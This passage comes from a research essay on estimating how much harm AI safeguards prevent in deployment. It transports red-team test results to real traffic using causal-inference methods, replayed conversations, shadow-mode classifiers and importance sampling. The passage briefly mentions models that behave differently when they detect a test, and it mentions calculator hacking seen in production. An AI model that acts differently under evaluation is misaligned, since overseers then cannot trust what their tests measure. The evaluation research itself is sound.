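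Tools are harder to reproduce, because a model's next step may depend on files or websites that have since changed. In a separate experiment with OpenAI employees' coding sessions, another model simulated the tools' responses. A third model then compared pairs of real and simulated sessions and had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This is encouraging for the realism of replays, but a session can look real without reproducing the right rate of misbehaviour.

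Replayed conversations also contained few signs of being a test, which matters because some models behave differently when they detect one. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. The rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate. The conventional tests included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to elicit deception. They did not include the Challenging Prompts, so we cannot assume that test recognition explains why those prompts forecast badly.

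All these forecasts compare one version of a model with the next, not the same model with one safeguard on and off. A developer could forecast a safeguard's effect by replaying the same conversations with and without it, but after launch the developer would normally see only traffic with the safeguard on. That would be enough to check the forecast harm rate with the safeguard. To check the rate without it, and so the safeguard's effect, the developer would have to run some traffic without the safeguard.

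Replays also give little evidence about the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The conversations come from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share them. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models. The forecasts missed the production rate by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

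This is a good result for prompts two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a further success with GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared. WildChat conversations triggered the behaviour at about the rate seen in production, although their users had been talking to much older models. Old prompts can therefore expose a new failure if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

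Individual forecasts were much less precise than the averages suggest. Sheahan and Carroll used five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and actual rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the actual rate. So if the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the actual number could be anywhere from about 1 to 110.

The errors were also concentrated in the six categories most related to agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, two thirds of them with no more than two user messages. It therefore contains few conversations that resemble an agent's work, which looks like a positivity problem.

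Outside researchers usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either, which can show, for instance, that the model's reasoning contradicted a false statement it made. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Errors grew most for forecasts of concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a doubtful answer as certain, and became about three times as large. For ordinary chat, the age and type of the conversations therefore seem to limit outside researchers more than the lack of access to the reasoning.

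### One safety update on hard cases and in production

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The update was a safeguard in the sense used here because it consisted partly of extra training. OpenAI reported its effect both on hard test cases and in production. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of test responses that met the company's standards before and after the update. The table converts these shares to failure rates so that the reductions can be compared.

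| Type of conversation | Failures on hard tests, before and after | Reduction on hard tests | Reduction in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The hard tests overstated the relative reduction in failures for mental-health symptoms and emotional reliance. About 35% of the mental-health failures remained in production, compared with 11% on the tests. For self-harm, the relative reductions in production and on the tests were almost equal.

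How OpenAI chose the cases may explain part of this. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) states that the tests for mental health and emotional reliance were new and built around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. If the update mainly repaired those kinds of case, a test full of them would exaggerate its benefit. But OpenAI built its older tests the same way, and these can understate the benefit. On two older sets of self-harm prompts in the addendum, the share of unsafe responses fell from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11.0%. These reductions of 47% and 44% are both smaller than the 65% reduction in production.

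However, OpenAI says it also introduced other safeguards during the period covered by the production figure for self-harm, so that figure does not isolate the update's effect. The production figures also compare replies before and after the update without a control group, so changes in what users asked could have affected them. When Allcott calculated what a before-and-after comparison would have found at the first ten Opower sites, the result was far from that of the randomised trials. Predicting a site's effect from trials at other sites was more accurate than estimating it from a non-randomised comparison at the site itself.

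Absolute effects differ much more between the test and real use than relative ones do. On the hard mental-health test, the failure rate fell by 65 percentage points. But OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if every reply to those messages had previously failed, a 65% reduction would prevent only 6.5 failures per 100,000 messages. That may still be many people given ChatGPT's size, but nobody could have derived that rate from the hard test alone.

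OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare the updated model with GPT-4o, an older model, on difficult conversations. They found that the updated model gave 39% fewer undesired responses for mental health, 52% fewer for self-harm and 42% fewer for emotional reliance. These reductions are smaller than those in the automated tests, but the two comparisons used different older models, prompts and judges, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings, so whether a response is undesired can itself be uncertain.

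### Protection against attackers, refusals among users

Published results for Anthropic's classifiers do not allow even this rough comparison, because they measure different outcomes for red-teamers and real users. Cunningham and colleagues tested robustness by having red-teamers make about 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that worked on most of the target questions. The researchers measured refusals by running the classifiers on live traffic throughout December 2025 in shadow mode, in which a classifier scores conversations without blocking any.

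They report both measures for this final system and three earlier designs, which shows that one measure does not stand in for the other:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 0.005 | 0.050% |

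The final system had the lowest vulnerability rate but refused more traffic than either intermediate design. Its advantage in robustness is also uncertain because only one vulnerability was found in it. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per 1,000 (at 95% confidence), which is above the previous generation's measured rate. Attempts by the same red-teamer are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

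Neither measure gives the amount of harm prevented among users, but shadow mode could have provided it. Users still received the model's replies in conversations that the classifier would have stopped, so a judge could have scored those replies for harm. The harmful replies would show how much harm the new classifier would have prevented beyond what existing safeguards had stopped, at least until users adapted to it.

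## What can be concluded if exchangeability holds only in part?

A test can still be useful if test prompts and users' prompts with the same X do not lead to harm equally often. The developer can assume that only the safeguard's effect carries over, and use deployment data to estimate the harm rate without the safeguard. Or it can keep the original formula and calculate how far exchangeability would have to fail to overturn the conclusion.

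### Carrying over only the difference or the ratio

Full exchangeability over S equates the average outcomes of test and target prompts in each arm. Two weaker conditions equate only a comparison between the arms:

- *Difference condition:* E[Y^0 − Y^1 | X, S = 1] = E[Y^0 − Y^1 | X, S = 0].
- *Ratio condition:* E[Y^1 | X, S = 1] / E[Y^0 | X, S = 1] = E[Y^1 | X, S = 0] / E[Y^0 | X, S = 0], where neither denominator is zero.

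In the running example, the safeguard cuts harm from 10% to 1% on plain test requests and from 60% to 30% on disguised ones. The differences are 9 and 30 percentage points, and the ratios are 0.1 and 0.5.

The difference condition gives the average effect in deployment, 10.05 points, without any outcomes from users. It does not give the remaining harm rate, because the developer doesn't know the rate from which to subtract those points. The ratio condition gives neither, since a tenth of an unknown rate is also unknown. To find the remaining harm rate, the developer needs the target population's harm rate without the safeguard.

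Suppose a judge scores replies that users received before the safeguard launched, and finds harm in 8% of replies to plain requests and 30% of replies to disguised ones. If 95% of requests are plain, the overall rate is 9.1%. Full exchangeability implied a rate of 12.5%, so it has failed in the arm without the safeguard.

Subtracting 9 points from 8% gives plain requests a harm rate of −1%, which is impossible, so the reduction cannot still be 9 points in deployment. The safeguard missed only 1 point of plain harm in the test, and deployment has 2 points less plain harm than the test, so at least 1 of those 2 points must be harm that the safeguard would have stopped.

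Carrying over the ratios gives 0.1 × 8% = 0.8% for plain requests and 0.5 × 30% = 15% for disguised ones. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.8% + 0.05 × 15% = 1.51%, down from 9.1%. The developer has to apply the ratios separately to each kind of request, because the test's overall ratio, 24.2/50, would give 4.4%.

The ratio condition can be false even though a ratio between 0 and 1 never produces an impossible rate. If the logs had shown 13% harm for plain requests, applying the difference would have given a predicted rate of 4% with the safeguard, and applying the ratio would have given 1.3%. Both rates are possible, and the logs could not show which was right.

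*Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson, 2022) shows with simple algebra that the two conditions also rarely hold together. Let p be the harm rate without the safeguard in the test, q the same rate in deployment, and r the ratio of the harm rate with the safeguard to the rate without it, assumed equal in both settings. The safeguard then reduces the harm rate by p(1 − r) in the test and by q(1 − r) in deployment. These reductions are equal only if r = 1, meaning the safeguard does nothing, or if p = q, in which case full exchangeability holds anyway. A developer who has given up full exchangeability must therefore choose between the two conditions.

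### Formulas for the weaker conditions

Write r(X) for the ratio of the test's harm rates with and without the safeguard. If all the logged traffic ran without the safeguard, then

E[Y^1 | S = 0] = E[ r(X) × E[Y | X, S = 0] | S = 0 ].

The developer can multiply each target harm rate by the test's ratio if the ratio condition holds, and can use the logged outcomes as Y^0 if consistency holds. The conditions on the test's two arms must still hold, and so must positivity of participation.

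In *Causal inference under transportability assumptions for conditional relative effect measures*, Wang, Levis and colleagues (2024) show that the developer does not need to model the logged outcomes and can simply multiply each one by the ratio for its kind of prompt, then average the results. Among 1,000 logged requests, 76 plain and 15 disguised ones led to harm, so the average is (76 × 0.1 + 15 × 0.5)/1,000, which is again 1.51%.

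Wang and colleagues also derive an estimator that tolerates errors in some of its models. In most cases, however, it needs a correct model of the harm rate in the test without the safeguard, because that rate is the denominator of every ratio. The estimate is also sensitive to small counts. The ratio of 0.1 for plain requests comes from 2 harmful outputs with the safeguard and 20 without. A third harmful output with the safeguard would raise the estimate from 1.51% to 1.89%.

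The logs may include traffic that already had the safeguard. If the developer switched it on first for suspicious accounts, the remaining accounts' harm rate is too low to represent all accounts. Dahabreh and colleagues handle this by assuming that target prompts without the safeguard are representative of all target prompts with the same covariates. This may require extra covariates, such as an account's history, but the developer needs to record those only in the logs. If no outcomes from deployment exist, the developer could borrow a harm rate from another product, but Dahabreh and colleagues consider this less than ideal because the borrowed rate needs its own transport assumption.

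*A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (Boughdiri, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to any measure that compares the two arms' averages. Each measure has an *effect function*, which calculates the harm rate with treatment from the effect and the harm rate without treatment. For the difference, the function subtracts the reduction from the untreated rate, and for the ratio, it multiplies the untreated rate by the ratio. The analyst applies the function to each kind of unit in the target, averages the results, and compares that average with the target's average without treatment.

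The table applies this method to the example. The odds ratio compares the odds of harm, which are the number of harmful outputs divided by the number of harmless ones. The survival ratio compares the shares of outputs that are harmless.

| What carries over from the test | Plain, safeguard on | Disguised, safeguard on | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rates themselves | 1% | 30% | 2.45% |
| Difference | −1% | 0% | −0.95% |
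| Ratio | 0.8% | 15% | 1.51% |
| Odds ratio | 0.78% | 10.9% | 1.29% |
| Survival ratio | −1.2% | −22.5% | −2.27% |

In simulations where only the effect carried over, Boughdiri and colleagues found that the usual estimators were accurate for the difference but not for the ratio or the odds ratio. Estimators that used the target's untreated outcomes were accurate for all three. For their real example, a drug for brain injury, they used only methods that assume full exchangeability, because effects that vary with patients' characteristics are hard to estimate from real data. A developer may find such effects easier to estimate, since it can run every test prompt with and without the safeguard.

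### Which measure is more stable?

Many epidemiologists expect ratios to vary less between populations than differences do. The best argument for this comes from Mindel Sheps, a physician and biostatistician who wrote in 1958 that an effect should be measured against the people the treatment could have affected. A treatment that prevents deaths can only help people who would otherwise have died, so the natural measure is the ratio of death rates. If a treatment causes deaths, the natural measure is the ratio of survival rates, because only people who would otherwise have lived can be harmed. According to *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022), a paper about this work, researchers in fields from entomology to philosophy have rediscovered the idea independently.

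*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives three conditions under which the argument works for a treatment that reduces risk. First, the treatment must never cause the outcome it is meant to prevent. Second, whether it would protect a person must be unrelated, given the covariates, to whether that person would have escaped the outcome without it. Third, the share of people whom the treatment protects must be the same in both populations.

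A classifier that can only replace an answer with a refusal meets the first requirement. Its ratio is the share of the model's harmful outputs that it lets through, which need not change when the model produces fewer of them. The classifier also increases refusals of harmless requests. Sheps's argument supports measuring that effect by the share of harmless requests that still get an answer, out of those that would have been answered without the classifier.

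The second requirement is more doubtful. A skilled writer may be better at getting past both the model's own refusals and the classifier, in which case the classifier tends to miss the prompts that would do harm. Refusal training may fail the first requirement too, because it can make an answer worse.

*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) argues for using the risk difference. In a mixed population, the risk difference is the average of the groups' differences, weighted only by group size, so X can omit covariates that predict harm without changing the difference. The risk ratio also depends on each group's risk without treatment, so the analyst must generally adjust for every predictor of the outcome that differs between the populations.

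This advantage is smaller when the outcome is a probability, because a treatment cannot remove more risk than there is. Colnet and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and in one of their examples the ratio is more stable than the difference. In trials of blood-pressure drugs, treated patients had 0.6 times the stroke risk of untreated patients, both in a group with an untreated risk of 20% and in one with a risk of 1.5%. Treatment lowered the risk by 8 percentage points in the first group and 0.6 in the second.

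Dahabreh and colleagues see no logical reason to prefer the ratio in general and recommend judging each case separately. For a classifier that only blocks, the ratio seems the better starting point. The difference would be better if deployment contained extra harm that the classifier never catches, since that harm adds the same amount to both arms. Causal graphs cannot settle the choice, because effects can be equal even when a selection diagram shows no reason for it, as Dahabreh and colleagues point out in their work on several trials.

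### How hidden kinds of prompt break the ratio

The ratio of 0.5 for disguised requests is an average over evasive requests, which the safeguard always misses, and detectable ones, which it always stops. Colnet and colleagues give the weights for such an average. If kind k has share s_k, a harm rate b_k without the safeguard and a ratio r_k, then

group ratio = Σ s_k × b_k × r_k / Σ s_k × b_k.

Each kind therefore counts toward the group's ratio in proportion to the harm it would do without the safeguard. That ratio can change if the kinds' shares or their harm rates change.

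Suppose first that only a tenth of users' disguised requests are evasive, and that both kinds lead to harm 30% of the time without the safeguard. The true ratio is then 0.1, so the harm rate for disguised requests is 3% instead of the predicted 15%, and the overall rate is 0.91% instead of 1.51%.

Suppose that half of disguised requests are evasive, as in the test, but that without the safeguard evasive requests succeed 50% of the time and detectable ones 10%. Evasive requests then account for five sixths of the harm without the safeguard, so the ratio is 0.83. The rate for disguised requests is 25%, and the overall rate is 2.01%.

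In both cases, the harm rate for disguised requests in the logs is 30%. Outcomes from before the launch measure how much harm there was to prevent, but not how much of it the safeguard would have prevented.

### Correcting for an assumed gap

A developer without outcomes from users, or without faith in either weaker condition, can ask how wrong full exchangeability would have to be. Dahabreh and colleagues do this with the bias function u(a, X) introduced earlier, the gap between test and target prompts that are alike in X. Rearranging its definition gives, for arm a,

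target average given X = test average given X − u(a, X).

The test supplies the first term on the right, because consistency and the conditions on its two arms make that term equal to the observed harm rate, written g_a(X) as before. Averaging over the target's covariates then gives

target harm rate in arm a = E[ g_a(X) | S = 0 ] − E[ u(a, X) | S = 0 ].

The first part is the usual transported estimate. The developer has to choose u and can subtract its average from any of the estimators. Doubly robust estimators are still protected against one wrong model if u is correct.

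In the main example, the transported harm rate with the safeguard on is 2.45%. Disguised requests produced harm 30% of the time in the test but 6% in deployment, a gap of 24 points caused by the excess of evasive prompts in the test. These requests make up 5% of the target, so the correction is 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 points, and the corrected rate is 1.25%. A gap of 9 points would be enough to lower the rate to 2%.

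The weaker conditions are special cases of this correction. The difference condition sets u(1, X) equal to u(0, X), and the ratio condition sets it to r(X) × u(0, X). Using the pre-launch logs, u(0, X) is 2 points for plain requests and 30 for disguised ones. The ratio condition then implies gaps of 0.2 and 15 points with the safeguard on, which again gives 2.45 − (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 15) = 1.51. With these logs, the developer has to guess only the gap with the safeguard on.

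Dahabreh and colleagues warn that subtracting a gap works best for outcomes without upper or lower limits. A harm rate must lie between 0% and 100%, so the developer must rule out gaps that would put it outside that range. With the safeguard on, the rate for plain requests is 1% in the test, so the rate in deployment can be at most 1 point lower but up to 99 points higher.

### Choosing a range for the gap

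The range chosen for u needs to be well justified. Dahabreh and colleagues show one way to choose it, using a trial of a hepatitis C drug that measured patients' platelet counts in thousands. They used results from one research centre to predict the drug's effect at another, and deliberately picked two centres with different effects. Across the trial's ten centres, average counts after treatment varied by about 40 among treated patients and 56 among untreated ones. They therefore considered gaps of up to 40 in the untreated arm and allowed the gaps in the two arms to differ by up to 60.

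The trial had run at both centres, so the prediction could be checked. After adjustment for covariates, the drug lowered counts by 36 at the first centre. Dahabreh and colleagues predicted a fall of about 50 at the second. The observed fall there was 62 with adjustment and 85 without, so the prediction was too small by 12 or 35. Both errors were within the range of 60. The gap between 62 and 85 also shows how uncertain the benchmark was with only 92 patients.

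By their formula, the predicted effect would disappear if the two arms' gaps differed by about 50 in the unfavourable direction. They put this point at 25 to 30, which is hard to reconcile with their estimates. With either figure, the range they chose includes values that would reverse the conclusion.

A developer could similarly compare harm rates across red teams, products or languages for prompts with the same X. But red teams all look for prompts that work, so their harm rates can differ much less from one another than from users' rates. If the developer can name the feature missing from X, it can do better by varying that feature directly. In the example, a 9-point gap means that 35% of users' disguised requests are evasive instead of half. People who know the traffic can judge whether that share is plausible more easily than they can judge a gap in potential outcomes.

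Past forecasts are more direct evidence. Most of the forecasts that Williams and colleagues made from replayed conversations were within a factor of two to five of the rate in production. A factor of two around 2.45% gives a range of 1.2% to 4.9%. A factor of five gives 0.5% to 12.25%, and the upper end is almost as high as the 12.5% predicted without a safeguard.

These factors do not carry over directly to red-team tests. Replays use real users' messages, so forecasts from red-team prompts may be less accurate. The forecasts also concerned very rare behaviour, for which several-fold errors are easier to make. Some causes of error would affect both arms, so the estimate of the safeguard's relative effect would be more accurate than the estimate of either harm rate.

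OpenAI's update for users in distress comes closer to the quantity needed because it allows a comparison of relative effects. For mental-health symptoms, 11% of the original failures remained on the hard tests and about 35% in production. If the ratio measured for plain requests were also about three times too low, and the true value were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the estimate from the pre-launch logs would rise from 1.51% to 3.03%. One comparison without a control group is not enough to define a range. A developer could gradually build a better range by recording its forecast and the later result for every safeguard.

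### Conclusions that survive only a narrow range

A conclusion's tipping point is the gap at which the conclusion changes. The table gives tipping points for the main example, with the safeguard on and a gap in only one kind of request at a time.

| Harm rate in deployment | Plain requests: deployment compared with test | Disguised requests: deployment compared with test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 points lower | 9 points lower |
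| 2.45% (no gap) | equal | equal |
| 2.5% | 0.05 points higher | 1 point higher |
| 4% | 1.6 points higher | 31 points higher |
| 6.25% | 4 points higher | impossible |

The same test supports some conclusions far better than others. The claim that harm stays below 2.5% fails if users' plain requests cause slightly more harm than the red team's. The claim that the safeguard at least halves the predicted harm of 12.5% still holds if harm from disguised requests differs by any amount between users and the red team, or if harm from plain requests is five times higher among users, as long as both don't happen together and the 12.5% is right.

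If the range is narrow, the conclusion may still be true, but it rests mainly on the assumption that the gap is small, so the developer should report the range of harm rates instead of the single estimate. The developer should also choose the plausible range before calculating the tipping point, because otherwise it is too easy to pick a range that stops just short of it.

Tipping points also show which prompts need more work. A gap of 1.6 points among plain requests would throw the estimate off as much as a gap of 31 points among disguised requests, which are the ones red-teamers worry about. Sampling error alone could hide a 1.6-point gap. With 2 harmful outputs from 200 plain test prompts, the true harm rate for such prompts could be as high as 3.6% (at 95% confidence), which would put the overall rate in deployment at 4.9%. More plain test prompts would reduce that uncertainty, but only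 outcomes from users' own plain requests could show whether the gap exists.

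## Which sampling designs would make exchangeability true?

If the developer tested the safeguard on a random sample of users' prompts, they would not have to guess how those prompts differ from the red team's.

Suppose the developer has a list of 10,000 real harmful requests and lets a random number generator pick some of them for the test. The chance of picking a request may depend on its recorded features X, such as whether it is disguised, but on nothing else. Among requests with the same X, the ones in the test (S = 1) then differ from the rest (S = 0) only by luck, even in features that nobody has recorded. In symbols,

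Pr[S = 1 | X, Y^0, Y^1] = Pr[S = 1 | X],

and therefore E[Y^a | X, S = 1] = E[Y^a | X, S = 0]. Exchangeability over S now follows from the way the developer chose the prompts, and nobody has to know what makes a request dangerous. Positivity of participation holds too, as long as every request on the list has some chance of selection.

### Nested trials

The closest medical equivalent is the nested trial, in which researchers list a sample of the target population and run the trial within it. Dahabreh, Haneuse and colleagues (2019), in *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial*, describe two versions, in which researchers record covariates either for everyone on the list or for all participants and a random fraction c of the non-participants. Because researchers know c, they can work out what share of the population joined. For example, 500 participants and 100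 non-participants sampled at c = 1/10 imply 1,000 non-participants in total, so a third joined.

In a non-nested design, the covariates of non-participants come from a separate source and c is unknown. The analyst can then estimate the average outcome for non-participants but not for the whole population. A red team's prompts pooled with a sample of logs form a non-nested design, because their ratio depends only on how many of each the developer collected.

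Even in a nested trial, patients decide whether to join. Wen, Dahabreh and Chiu (2026), in *Generalizing Conditional Average Treatment Effects From Nested Randomized Trials to Trial‐Eligible Individuals*, note that researchers usually know the probability of treatment, because they set it, but generally not the probability of joining. Exchangeability over S therefore remains an assumption. Researchers could avoid this assumption by drawing participants at random from the population, but *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* points out that this is often not feasible. Sampling prompts does not depend on a decision to join, so a developer can draw them at random from its logs and replay each one with the safeguard on and off.

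### Oversampling dangerous requests

In the running example, 9,500 of the 10,000 listed requests are plain and 500 are disguised. A simple random sample of 400 would contain only about 20 disguised requests. To learn more about them, the developer can draw 200 requests of each kind and weight each request by one over its chance of selection. The weights are 9,500/200 = 47.5 for plain requests and 500/200 = 2.5 for disguised ones. The table shows the expected results if a tenth of users' disguised requests are evasive.

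| | On the list | Replayed | Weight | Harmful, safeguard off | Harmful, safeguard on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9,500 | 200 | 47.5 | 20 | 2 |
| Disguised | 500 | 200 | 2.5 | 120 | 12 |

The harm rate is (20 × 47.5 + 120 × 2.5)/10,000 = 12.5% without the safeguard and (2 × 47.5 + 12 × 2.5)/10,000 = 1.25% with it. The weights 47.5 and 2.5 give the rates for the whole list. The inverse-odds weights, 46.5 and 1.5, would give the rates for the 9,600 requests that the developer did not replay.

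The true rate with the safeguard is also 1.25%, whereas the red team's prompts gave an estimate of 2.45% because they included too many evasive requests. X does not distinguish evasive requests from detectable ones here either, but a random draw from the disguised requests picks both kinds at the same rate. Dahabreh and colleagues describe inverse-odds weighting as treating trial participants like a survey sample whose selection probabilities the analyst has to estimate. Estimated probabilities can correct only for features in X, but a developer who sets the probabilities also balances the features it has missed.

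Labelling errors do less damage for the same reason. Suppose the labeller recognises only half of the disguised requests, so the list is labelled as 9,750 plain requests and 250 disguised ones. The developer draws 200 from each group, with weights of 48.75 and 1.25. The "plain" group now includes 250 disguised requests, but the sample from that group includes them in the same proportion on average, so the estimate without the safeguard still averages 12.5%. With the red team's prompts, the same labelling error made the estimate too low.

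If a filter compiled the list of 10,000 harmful requests from ordinary traffic, any harmful requests it missed had no chance of being sampled. The developer should therefore also sample some of the traffic that the filter classified as harmless.

An estimate can still be imprecise when the sampling probabilities are known. Most of the 1.25% comes from only two harmful outputs on plain requests, and the true rate could be as high as about 3.7%. If 2,000 plain requests had produced 20 harmful outputs, that upper limit would be about 1.8%. If the developer cared only about the overall rate with the safeguard on, the best split of 400 replays would be about 355 plain requests and 45 disguised ones. Drawing 200 of each gives up some precision on the overall rate to learn more about disguised requests.

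Oversampling can also help measure wrongful refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% of a harder set. A small random sample of all traffic might contain hardly any difficult chemistry questions, so a developer concerned about wrongly refusing chemists should sample their requests separately.

### Rare failures

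Ordinary sampling becomes impractical when harm is very rare. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million random draws. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing from a distribution Q in which failures are common, then weighting each draw Z by P(Z)/Q(Z) to correct for the difference from the real distribution P. Drawing 200 plain and 200 disguised requests is a simple case. Each plain request gets a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and each disguised request a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, the same ratio as 47.5 to 2.5.

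Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of several maths problems by changing the names and numbers, and counted a failure when a majority vote over repeated answers was wrong. On one problem, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. To find a good Q, they used the cross-entropy method, a computer search that starts with uniform draws and then repeatedly raises the probability of values that appear in failures. They also mixed some uniform draws into Q. If these make up 10% of Q, no weight can exceed 10.

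This method needed up to 156 times fewer draws than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. That figure comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, with majority votes over 16 answers. With votes over four answers, the gain on the same problem almost vanished because failures were less concentrated. Users normally see one answer rather than a majority vote, so a developer should expect smaller gains. The study also measured arithmetic mistakes, and harmful outputs may not be as concentrated.

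Harm can also be rare because a model seldom gives a harmful answer to a particular request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at each step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

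To estimate such small probabilities, Angell and colleagues used a steering vector to make an unsafe version of each model. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe version. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. If the safeguard is a classifier that only blocks outputs, a developer could run it on the same answers to estimate the harm rate with and without the safeguard. The method requires the model's weights, which developers have. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single requests to models without extended reasoning, and relied on another model to judge harm.

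A precise estimate of the risk from one request is a poor guide to the risk from others. In one case, rewording a request without a jailbreak attempt raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful answer from 0.0002 to 0.45. Angell and colleagues therefore used estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers had split the set at random, which made the two parts exchangeable by design. To get the same guarantee, a developer would have to base its estimates on requests drawn from those of its users.

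Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show why known sampling probabilities are not enough. Their method needs only a model's replies, and estimates the probability of extreme behaviour from as few as 200 of them. It breaks a rare event into steps. If 10% of prompts pass a first level of severity, 10% of those pass a second and 10% of those a third, the probability of reaching the third is 1 in 1,000. The researchers generated the prompts by using a second language model to turn random numbers into text, so they knew the prompts' distribution exactly. But users do not write such prompts, and the researchers warn against reading the results as estimates of "deployment prevalence".

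Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by oversampling risky conversations from real traffic and then correcting for the oversampling. This works well for finding rare harm if the developer can tell which conversations are likely to contain it. Suppose 100 of 10 million logged requests lead to harm, and a risk score that takes little compute puts 90 of those 100 in a group of 10,000. A random sample of 100,000 requests would contain about one harmful request. If the developer instead replays the whole risky group and 90,000 of the other requests, it finds all 90.

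The 90,000 sampled lower-risk requests will probably include none of the other ten harmful requests, and any that does turn up gets a weight of 111. Finding none would still be consistent with a rate as high as 3.3 harmful requests per 100,000 in the lower-risk group, where the actual rate is about 0.1. Oversampling therefore measures harm much better among requests with high risk scores than among the rest.

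### Correcting machine scores

People cannot read every output from a large sample, so developers usually rely on a model to judge them. Prediction-powered inference corrects the model's scores with a smaller number of human ones. The textbook by Stanford AIMS Lab gives the formula and notes that it has the same structure as the doubly robust estimator:

estimate = average machine score over all outputs + average of (human score − machine score) over the outputs that people scored.

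Suppose the developer replays all 10,000 requests without the safeguard, and the judge model marks 15% of the outputs as harmful. People then score 400 outputs drawn at random. They reject 14 of the judge's harmful verdicts and find 4 harmful outputs that it missed. The correction is (4 − 14)/400 = −2.5 points, which lowers the estimate to 12.5%. Its standard error is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.7 for the human scores alone. Without the judge, people would have to score about 880 outputs to get the same precision.

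The correction is valid only if people score a random sample of outputs. If they scored only the outputs that the judge marked as harmful, they would never see the harmful outputs it missed. They can sample the marked outputs at a higher rate if the developer knows the selection probabilities and weights the scores to match. The developer also needs a separate correction for each arm, because the judge may make different errors when the safeguard is on.

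### Replay, shadow deployment and staged rollout

Developers can apply a safeguard to real traffic by replaying logged requests, running the safeguard on live traffic without letting it act (shadow deployment), or switching it on for randomly chosen users (a staged rollout). The table shows which of the five conditions each design ensures.

| Condition | Replay | Shadow deployment | Staged rollout |
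|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Open, because the replay may differ from the live product | Secured up to the first block | Secured unless users affect one another |
| Exchangeability between arms | Secured by running each request in both arms | Secured if the safeguard only blocks | Secured by random assignment |
| Positivity of treatment | Secured | Secured if the safeguard only blocks | Secured |
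| Exchangeability over S | Secured for the logged traffic | Secured for live traffic | Secured if users enter at random |
| Positivity of participation | Open for traffic missing from the logs | Secured if the safeguard reads all traffic | Secured if any user can enter |

*Replay.* Differences between the replay and the live product caused most of the largest errors in the forecasts by Williams and colleagues, and tools make such differences hard to avoid. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulation before testing them on customers. The simulation uses mock versions of any tools that could change a customer's records, so it doesn't test the effects of the agents' actions.

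Replay also shows only the next reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were comparing model versions. A safeguard that blocks a request probably changes the user's next message much more than a new model version does.

Privacy rules limit which requests a developer can replay. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models, removed identifying details automatically and left out temporary chats. Someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to use a temporary chat, so the missing traffic may be more harmful than the rest. The developer can at least report what share of all traffic is missing and calculate bounds on the safeguard's effect. Replay also has an ethical advantage, because no user receives the harmful replies that the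 model produces without the safeguard.

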